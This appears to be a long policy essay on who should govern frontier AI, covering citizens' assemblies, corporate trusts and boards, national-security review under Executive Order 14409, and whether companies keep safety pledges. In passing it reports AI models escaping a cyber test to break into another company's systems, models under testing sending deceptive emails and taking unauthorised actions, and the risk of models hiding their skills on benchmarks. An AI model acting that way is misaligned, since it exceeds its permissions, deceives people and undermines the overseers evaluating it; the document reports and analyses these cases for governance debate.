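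One precedent is the 2021 Global Assembly, in which 100 people chosen by a worldwide lottery wrote a declaration for the UN climate conference. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that organisers were setting up a more lasting global assembly, initially for climate. It argues that such an institution could bring missing public voices into AI policy.

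Landemore doubts there is time to begin with assemblies in every country. She would start with an online consultation through widely used AI products such as ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Within months, the consultation could produce a draft statement of what people in each region want from AI. Online discussions between people would then test and correct the draft. National assemblies, referendums and finally a global assembly could replace it later.

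The first stage is flawed because AI companies would use their own models to summarise what the public wants from those companies. Landemore acknowledges that the models' values can be more extreme than those of average people in the countries surveyed, and that models tend to flatten moral differences. She suggests having several companies' models check one another, but a few developers would still control all of them. It would help to keep the original answers and have independent researchers summarise a sample by hand, but the consultation would still miss people who don't use AI.

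The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She admits that many of its signatories violate it daily. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or computer chips, but that depends on the states that control them, including the United States.

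One Project has the same problem. It argues that a global framework could work without China if the democracies that control the chip supply chain cooperated, but such a framework could hardly work without the United States, where most of the companies are. Since August 2025, all 193 UN member states have had a seat in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue lets other governments raise concerns but gives them no power to inspect or stop an American model.

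### Workers on the board

One Project takes Germany as its model for sharing power inside companies. Employees' representatives there hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, which appoint and oversee the managers. The representatives can see the board's papers and argue their case, but they can't block a decision by themselves because the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, breaks ties.

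Employee seats on an AI developer's board would put people who know the models well in meetings with those who decide on a launch. An employee director could ask why the company had skipped a test and insist that the minutes record the answer. But many employees at AI companies own shares, so they may benefit from a fast launch as much as investors do.

Employees of AI developers are also the wrong workers to represent the public on many questions. Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 64%, and most of the people who reported it work for companies that buy AI or compete with it. A seat on their own employer's board would give them a vote on how it introduces AI, but no influence over what developers train or release. For those decisions they would still need a legislature, a regulator or an assembly.

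Anthropic's employees can vote on limited matters through special shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz says these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees pledge to charity. On his reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to protect the company's public mission.

### Trustees and foundations

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company created the trust of that name. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over the harm it might do them, but the general public can't. Ordinary company law doesn't help much, because shareholders elect the directors and only shareholders can sue them. Anthropic therefore gave five trustees with no financial stake in the company a special class of share, which lets them elect and remove directors and requires the company to tell them about certain major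 changes.

The trustees can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, citing the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to either persuade the directors to intervene or replace them. Anthropic says directors appointed by the Trust now form a majority of the board.

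That majority may be weaker than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated digest of press reports, reports that the Trust elects three directors alone and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates a seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If the digest is right, the trustees could count on only three of seven votes in a serious dispute with the founders. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, is joining the nominating committee. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

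The Trust doesn't represent the public in the usual sense either. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees have elected their successors since. No outsider can remove a trustee for doing a bad job. Anthropic says one trustee, Tino Cuéllar, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left later that year to join the company. A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to upset its managers, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient. A waiting period like the one California imposes on some auditors would be an easy improvement.

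OpenAI gives a similar role to a charity. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company and received about a quarter of its shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) notes that a special share would let the Foundation control the company's board even if it sold that stake. One advantage over Anthropic's Trust is that public officials helped write the agreement. California's attorney general says in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he secured concessions to make sure the company would prioritise safety.

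But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement. When those nine consider whether the company is putting profit ahead of the mission, they are judging their own decisions. Paul Christiano became the second director without a seat on the company's board in September 2026. He is an AI safety researcher and was one of Anthropic's first trustees, so the two companies have drawn on the same small circle of experts.

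The Foundation's money creates another conflict. By December 2026 it had $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States (Slashdot: *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). Much of that is presumably OpenAI stock. If all of it were, a delayed launch that cut the share price by 10% would cost the Foundation nearly $17 billion that it could have spent on medical research. Anthropic's trustees don't have this problem, because their share carries no right to profits.

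In 2025 OpenAI also asked a temporary advisory board, which included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, how the nonprofit should do its charitable work. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the board recommended consulting extensively with communities affected by AI. The advice wasn't binding, and it concerned charitable giving, a much smaller question than whether to release a model.

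### What happened to Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a longer record than either of these bodies. Users can appeal to it when they think Meta was wrong to remove a post. Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts, but its advice on general policy isn't binding. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, though Meta can respond by refusing.

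The Board's power over individual posts did not extend to Meta's policies. At the start of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's American fact-checking programme and looser rules on subjects such as immigration. The Board sharply criticised the changes that April (Quartz, 2026), but Meta had already made them. An AI oversight board with the same powers could tell a company that its model should have refused a particular request, but the company could adopt a new release policy without telling the board first.

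The Board also depends on Meta for money. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) says Meta had cut the Board's budget and told members it might stop paying after 2028. In May 2026 Meta added $13 million to fund the Board through 2028. The money goes into a trust from which Meta can't withdraw it, a good design that other companies could copy. The trust protects the Board from punishment over this year's decisions, but members who want the Board to continue after 2028 still have a reason to keep Meta happy.

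Frazier complains that the Board is an elite body with no direct connection to users and too little capacity for the number of appeals. Choosing members by lot would help with the first problem but not the second, and a randomly chosen board that relied on Meta's money would be in the same position in 2029.

### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Most legislators don't understand AI and rely on advisers, so the common objection that ordinary citizens don't understand it applies to legislatures as well as citizens' assemblies. Some questions do need specialists, and *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests dividing the work by task. Assemblies would decide what society values and how much risk it will accept, set limits on emergency action in advance, and later review whether officials and companies stayed within those limits. Specialists would work out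 what went wrong in a technical incident.

This seems broadly right, but questions of value are hard to separate from technical ones. Suppose an assembly makes the value judgement that no model should be released if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Specialists then have to estimate the chance, and one team might say 1 in 1,000 while another says 1 in 100,000. The first estimate would block the release and the second would allow it, so whoever chooses between them makes the decision. The assembly would therefore also need to say what should happen when experts disagree, for instance that the company must wait until they have narrowed the gap.

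A more serious objection is that assemblies are slow. One Project says an assembly can produce policy in weeks, and the Swiss one sat for only four days. But its organisers had to send out letters and questionnaires first, and they published the final report three months after the last session. That is too long to wait if a model is attacking other companies' computers. Xiyue's advance limits are a good answer. An assembly could decide in January that officials may suspend a model for ten days on stated grounds, and officials could then act within an hour in June. For ordinary releases, a standing assembly would be faster than a new one each time because its members would already be trained.

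Secrecy limits how an assembly can use some evidence. If a hundred members of the public read a detailed account of how to defeat a model's bioweapons safeguards, it might leak. One Project replies that its assembly would set the framework without approving individual classified operations, much as Congress doesn't approve individual military missions. This works well for setting values and general limits, because members need to know how bad an attack could be but not how to carry one out. Reviewing a company's conduct is harder, because facts that embarrass the company may be mixed in with dangerous ones. A few members, sworn to secrecy as American grand jurors are, could examine the full record and tell the rest whether the public summary was fair.

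### Who convenes the assembly

Whoever runs an assembly chooses the question, the witnesses and the facilitators, and can influence the result without breaking any rule. The EPFL AI Center hosted the Swiss assembly and helped pay for it, and one of its professors helped organise it and gave the main introductory talk on AI. The assembly then proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. On average, members also viewed AI more favourably after the assembly than before.

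Nothing suggests that the organisers pushed for any of this. In an exit survey of 39 participants, EPFL scored 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But participants can judge only the evidence they heard, and may not notice which witnesses weren't invited. If a university with a good reputation can't avoid this appearance of a conflict of interest, an AI company running an assembly on its own products can't either.

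Landemore and colleagues want the United Nations to commission a global assembly but leave separate groups to design and organise it, with former assembly members among those in charge. The same division could work within one country. A legislature could commission the assembly and promise a public vote on its proposals, a statistical office could draw the names, and members could call witnesses the organisers had left out. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, goes further with a permanent citizens' council that chooses the topics for its assemblies. Such a council could put an AI company's plans on the agenda even if neither the company nor the government wanted to discuss them.

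## Control led by national-security agencies

Some evidence about frontier AI is too dangerous to show a citizens' assembly or print in a public report, and security agencies handle secrets like these every day. Supporters of agency control think frontier AI is starting to resemble the things these agencies already guard, such as codes and nuclear weapons.

### Why security agencies might need to be in charge

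A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief get in, so it matters who uses the model first. Models have also exploited flaws that nobody asked them to attack. In August 2026 Meta became the third major developer to disclose such a case. Nolan reports that its Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a badly configured cyber test, broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. If the government sees a model with these abilities early, it can help hospitals and power companies fix their systems before attackers get the model.

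The second argument is that security agencies can help protect models from theft. A state that steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can then train the safeguards away. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of security. They concluded that no company could yet reach the highest level, which would stop most operations by the most capable states, and that companies would need the national-security community's help to reach it. A company can encrypt files and vet staff, but it can't spy on a foreign intelligence service to find out which of the company's engineers the service has recruited.

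Some threats are classified. A developer can't easily check whether its model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, because many of the correct answers are secret under American law. Anthropic has therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on such tests. Cryptography raises a similar problem. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the government assessed in December that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, is better placed than any company to judge that, but outsiders have to trust its judgment.

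These arguments don't all support the same amount of control. An agency can catch spies without having a say over when a company releases a model. Tests against classified information require staff with security clearances, but those staff could work for a civilian regulator. The argument about software flaws supports the most control, because it gives the government a reason to delay a release until defenders have had time to fix the flaws.

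### Two versions of the security case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to match human AI researchers by about 2027 and then speed up their own development, which would give the leading country a decisive military advantage. He thought the companies' security was too poor to stop China from stealing their most important secrets, and that no start-up could be trusted with so much power. So he predicted that the US government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. The companies might work for it as contractors, as Boeing does for the Pentagon, on secure sites and under a chain of command headed by the president. He also argued that a lead China couldn't steal would give the United States time to make its models safe.

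Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share his fear of theft but reject a state-run race to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that China would see such a project as a threat to its survival and wouldn't wait for it to succeed. China could hack the project or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under their plan, security agencies would watch rival projects and be ready to disable dangerous ones. Governments would also track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear bombs, mainly to keep powerful AI away from terrorists.

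They differ mainly over what China would do. If China would tolerate an American lead or fail to disrupt it, Aschenbrenner's project could buy time for safety. If China would attack before the project finished, the project would cause the crisis it was supposed to prevent. The second view seems more realistic about how a frightened state behaves, but deterrence requires each side to know how close the other is to success. A research breakthrough is much harder to detect than a missile silo, so a state could bomb a project that was years from succeeding or ignore one that was weeks away.

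By December 2026 the United States had a voluntary review of models and a temporary task force. Aschenbrenner was right that the security agencies would get involved, but the companies still made most of the decisions.

### From voluntary tests to nationalisation

A government can choose from several forms of control. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | What the government gains | What the company can still do | American example |
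|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | A look at the models a company chooses to share | Refuse, or release the model anyway | CAISI's testing agreements |
| Classified review before release | Early access, and a secret judgement of the danger | The same, unless a law makes the review compulsory | Executive Order 14409 |
| Security requirements | A say in how the company guards its weights and vets its staff | Build and release what it likes | Rules for contractors that hold military secrets |
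| Export licensing | A veto on who abroad can use a model or buy chips | Sell at home | Export controls on Fable 5 |
| Compelled access | Information or work the company would rather not provide | Challenge the order in court | Reports on large training runs, required in 2023 |
| Joint state-company project | A share in deciding what to build | Negotiate terms, or leave | The Genesis Mission, in a mild form |
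| Nationalisation | Ownership and full control | Claim compensation | None for AI |

CAISI's testing agreements began in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026), an article that appears to be AI-written. The agreements provide for testing models for national-security risks in classified environments before release. So a civilian body can do at least some of the work that supporters of security control say only security agencies can do.

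The ranking is rough because a weaker form of control can have a larger effect than a stronger one. The export controls on Fable 5 led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone, not just foreign customers. The main American example of compelled access gave the government only information. In 2023 President Biden used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests, under an order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The government can also use the Act to make a company put government orders ahead of its other customers, which would be a much heavier burden.

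The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research. E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed memorandums of understanding to advance it. The mission is a joint project only in a loose sense, because cooperating on science doesn't give officials a say in how these companies train their models. Aschenbrenner envisioned something much closer to shared management.

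Nationalisation would probably need an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. An AI company would also be harder to take over than a steel mill, because much of its value depends on researchers who could resign.

Haydn Belfield combines several of these forms in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), in which he proposes four institutions:

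1. National regulation. Large training runs need approval in advance and a check before release. This resembles pre-release review, but is compulsory.
2. An International AI Agency. It checks that countries' rules meet a common standard, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear programmes. This is an information right over governments more than over companies.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement. Countries without certified rules can't import advanced chips. This is export licensing, with a published condition for getting the licence.
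4. An allied public-private partnership. The United States, its allies and the companies carry out frontier training runs together, so this is a joint project.

The plan relies on access to chips, which gives countries that want them a reason to accept the rules and inspections. A civilian regulator could run the first institution, while the third and fourth would depend much more on security agencies. Belfield thinks an allied project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single country or by large technology companies. He accepts that these institutions could take years or decades to build, which is a serious drawback if Aschenbrenner is even roughly right about timing.

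### Executive Order 14409

The US government chose one of the milder forms of control by national-security agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May 2026 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He signed the scaled-back version on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

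It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review process. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, was only to be consulted. The process works like this:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how good a model is at cyber operations, along with a threshold for calling it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
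3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

If a developer plans to let a group of banks try a covered model on 1 October, it could give the government access from 1 September. The banks could then spend October looking for flaws in their own systems. Under the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the time before public release. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month.

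Early access is useful only if someone fixes the flaws, so the order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm software flaws and help distribute patches. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models. These are sensible choices, since few of them can afford a team of security researchers.

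Developers don't have to take part. The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI. But that limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export law against Fable 5. That would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary in form" and stresses how much machinery the government is building around it.

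The secrecy also creates problems for developers, because officials share their assessments with them only "as appropriate". A company might learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order, though it might have a claim under a contract or another law.

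The threshold covers only cyber skills. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful for making a biological weapon would fall outside the definition. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, if the developer consented.

### The framework companies saw in August

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework on schedule by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the framework was expected to mirror reviews already under way, such as the government's close work with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Officials briefed companies on 4 August but did not publish the document, so what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting.

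According to Nolan's sources and the other reports she cites, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national-security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. This scope seems broader than the order's cyber threshold, although nobody outside the briefing can compare the two properly. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews it. The framework apparently excludes models whose weights anyone can download, including those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

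During the review, submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and the company's staff have limited access. This could be the framework's most important provision, since many other proposals neglect the use of unreleased models inside companies. But officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, so a company could use a model for its own research for months and restrict it only for the last 30 days.

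There is no public list of participants. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds Microsoft and several smaller companies. Neither mentions xAI, but they don't claim their lists are complete. Agreeing also committed the companies to little, because a company can still decide not to submit its next model.

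Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, considers the arrangement a licensing system in all but name. Keeping the benchmark questions secret makes sense, because a developer that had seen them could train a model to hide its skills on them. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the way a company can dispute a decision, all of which the government could publish without helping an attacker.

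### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in August, as its chair. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The intelligence agencies had wanted a bigger role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

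*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Its report to Trump is due 120 days later, about 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists many subjects for the report, including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation.

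CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the leaders divided up the work:

| Group | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Working group on carrying out the White House Accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director |
| Reporting and response, including a system for companies to report incidents | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |

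The Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, will lead the study. He invests in technology companies and reportedly helped to weaken the June order, which raises doubts about whether the study will take the case for compulsory rules seriously.

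Despite its leadership, the Force looks a lot like self-governance. *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* (Hindustan Times), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks and look for ways to improve the government's response under existing powers. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that participants discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. But the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

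The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which includes the FBI and the National Security Division and serves as the department's main contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum, which focuses on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law. Prosecutors can punish a company for fraud but would struggle to prosecute it for releasing a dangerous model if no law forbids the release.

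Representative Lori Trahan objects that the Force has no durable strategy or authorisation from Congress. The Force can extend its work beyond 120 days or pass its functions to an agency, so it could become permanent. But the next president could abolish it, and nobody outside the White House has a right to see its full findings.

### Can security agencies judge civilian harms?

Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". One reason is that security agencies tend to look for enemies and weapons, while many of the harms people worry about involve neither. For example, the NSA's cyber benchmarks wouldn't measure job losses, and a chatbot that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves could pass them if it showed no hacking ability.

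There is some evidence that a focus on security crowds out other concerns. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower focus may have made the institute better at testing for cyberattacks and bioweapons, but somebody else has to examine the harms it no longer covers.

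The NSA has a more specific conflict of interest because it exploits software flaws as well as fixing them. In 2017 hackers leaked a tool the NSA had built to exploit a flaw in Windows. Within a month, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many computers didn't have it. An agency that uses an AI model to find a flaw in a widely used program might be tempted to keep the flaw secret and use it against a foreign government. The clearinghouse is a partial safeguard, since the Treasury leads it and its job is to get flaws fixed.

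WannaCry is also evidence that secrets are not always safe with a security agency. Government testing carries risks too. Nolan reports that in July 2026 two models being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, and it is now building tighter controls.

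Supporters can reply that security agencies don't have to judge every harm. The Force will pass its findings on workers to the Department of Labor, and two of its four leaders run civilian agencies. This is reasonable if civilian bodies have comparable powers, but in the United States they mostly don't. It would be better if a civilian regulator made the final decision with the NSA's advice. The regulator's staff could hold clearances and read the classified evidence, and the regulator could consider both the risk of a cyberattack and the harm a delay would do to hospitals that want to use the model.

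### Would security control speed up a race with China?

The other main objection is that putting security agencies in charge turns a commercial race into a military one. A defence ministry that thinks it will come second may fear losing a war, which gives it much more reason to cut corners on safety than a company that would only lose customers. A secret American programme could also lead Chinese officials to assume the worst and speed up their own.

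Clayton's statements support this worry. He has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first will help the United States deal with the risks. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. This gives the agencies that review models a reason to want the models quickly, which could make them less patient reviewers. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in China, describes the change in its title. One article doesn't show what the Chinese government thinks, but it does show that Chinese analysts are watching.

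Defenders of security control have two good replies. The first is that better security can make it easier to slow down. If China can steal each new American model within weeks, racing ahead does little to increase the American lead. If the models are secure, the United States can use some of its lead for safety work without immediately falling behind. The second is that rivals can agree on limits only if they can check compliance, and spies often do the checking. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Large data centres are also visible from above, though satellite images don't show what a company is training inside one.

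The objection is stronger against some kinds of control than others. Protecting model weights from thieves doesn't make any model more capable, and a 30-day review slows American developers slightly. A national project to reach superintelligence first is much more likely to provoke China. Belfield's allied project could have the same effect, because China might see little difference between an American project and one that includes Britain and Japan. His chip agreement at least offers China something in return for accepting inspections. But Chinese leaders would have to believe that the United States would keep supplying chips after they complied, and years of American export controls have given them reason to doubt it.

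## Do companies keep safety promises that cost them?

The case for outside control, whether by civilians or by security agencies, would be much weaker if AI companies reliably kept their own safety promises. The most informative promises are those a company can keep only by giving up money or part of its lead. Keeping an easy promise proves very little. For example, every developer is happy to publish a list of what its new model can do, because the list also advertises the model.

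Supporters of self-governance expect companies to keep safety promises even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, because an accident at one company would hurt them all and because some of their leaders are sincerely worried about the technology. The best evidence for this view would be a company that held back a finished product before any outsider had found a problem with it, while its rivals carried on. Supporters of public regulation expect companies to keep only the easy promises and rewrite the rest. People who want security agencies in charge should expect companies to do worst on promises to guard model weights, because doing so is expensive and wins few customers. All three groups would expect a company to pause after an embarrassing public accident, so such a pause is weak evidence for any of their views.

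### Scores for the 2023 and 2024 commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed later. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and label AI-generated images and audio.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The average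 across all the companies scored was 53%.

The cheap promises tended to do better. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had visibly arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average on that commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

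Critics of self-governance would predict roughly these scores, but secrecy could also produce them. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how is scored as failing. Some signatories also had little to guard, because they mostly don't develop models. The scoring was sometimes generous too, since companies with no audio or image models automatically got full marks for labelling such models' output.

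A high score also doesn't mean the commitments changed what a company did, since OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

The next set of promises was more demanding. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leading developers agreed in May 2024 that each would publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. In extreme cases, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. A company that kept this promise could lose a product it had spent a billion dollars building.

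Many signatories didn't publish the framework, even though the promise mostly required writing a document. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. Other companies had joined by then, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of twenty signatories with no published framework, including all three Chinese ones.

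SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, has published the most detailed assessment of the safety frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

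Some of the low marks reflect a demanding standard for a young industry, but the wording of the pause clauses is harder to excuse. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and several measured risk relative to what competitors were doing. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A company that promises only to consider pausing could comply fully with its framework without ever holding back a model.

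Neither study observed what happened inside a company. Wang and colleagues scored companies' disclosures about their conduct, and SaferAI scored their written policies. Public documents can show that a company never published a framework, but not that its executives ignored its framework just before a launch.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning vague commitments into specific controls that a reviewer can test. For example, a promise to restrict access to model weights could become a rule that a named manager approves every user and removes departing staff within a day. A reviewer could then compare the access list with the company's staff records. This should work well for routine promises, but less well for the promise to stop, which may come up only once, with no earlier cases for the reviewer to examine.

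### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause development in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It committed to pause if its models outgrew its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, calls this the only commitment in the document that really bound the company, and notes that Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion.

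Anthropic dropped the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its place, Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it grades itself on, and regular reports on the risks of its models. The policy also has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry.

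Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest safeguards would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful one would lose its chance to study the most capable models. Anthropic also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and that no company could reach the strictest levels of protection alone. RAND's researchers had said much the same about the highest level of security for model weights.

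These are serious reasons, and the argument about rivals may well be right. But competition was already the obvious threat to the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause whatever rivals do is useful only if the company keeps it when rivals don't pause. The episode is therefore probably stronger evidence against self-governance than against Anthropic. If one of the companies most worried about AI concludes that it can't stop alone, its less worried competitors are unlikely to stop without a law that binds them all.

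Anthropic did at least change the promise openly instead of breaking it in secret. Outsiders can't tell whether the old version would soon have forced a pause. The company has kept revising the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions can correct a bad threshold or weaken a good one. SaferAI's researchers want companies to publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, so that readers can tell which has happened. Anthropic's policy includes a changelog, which makes this easier.

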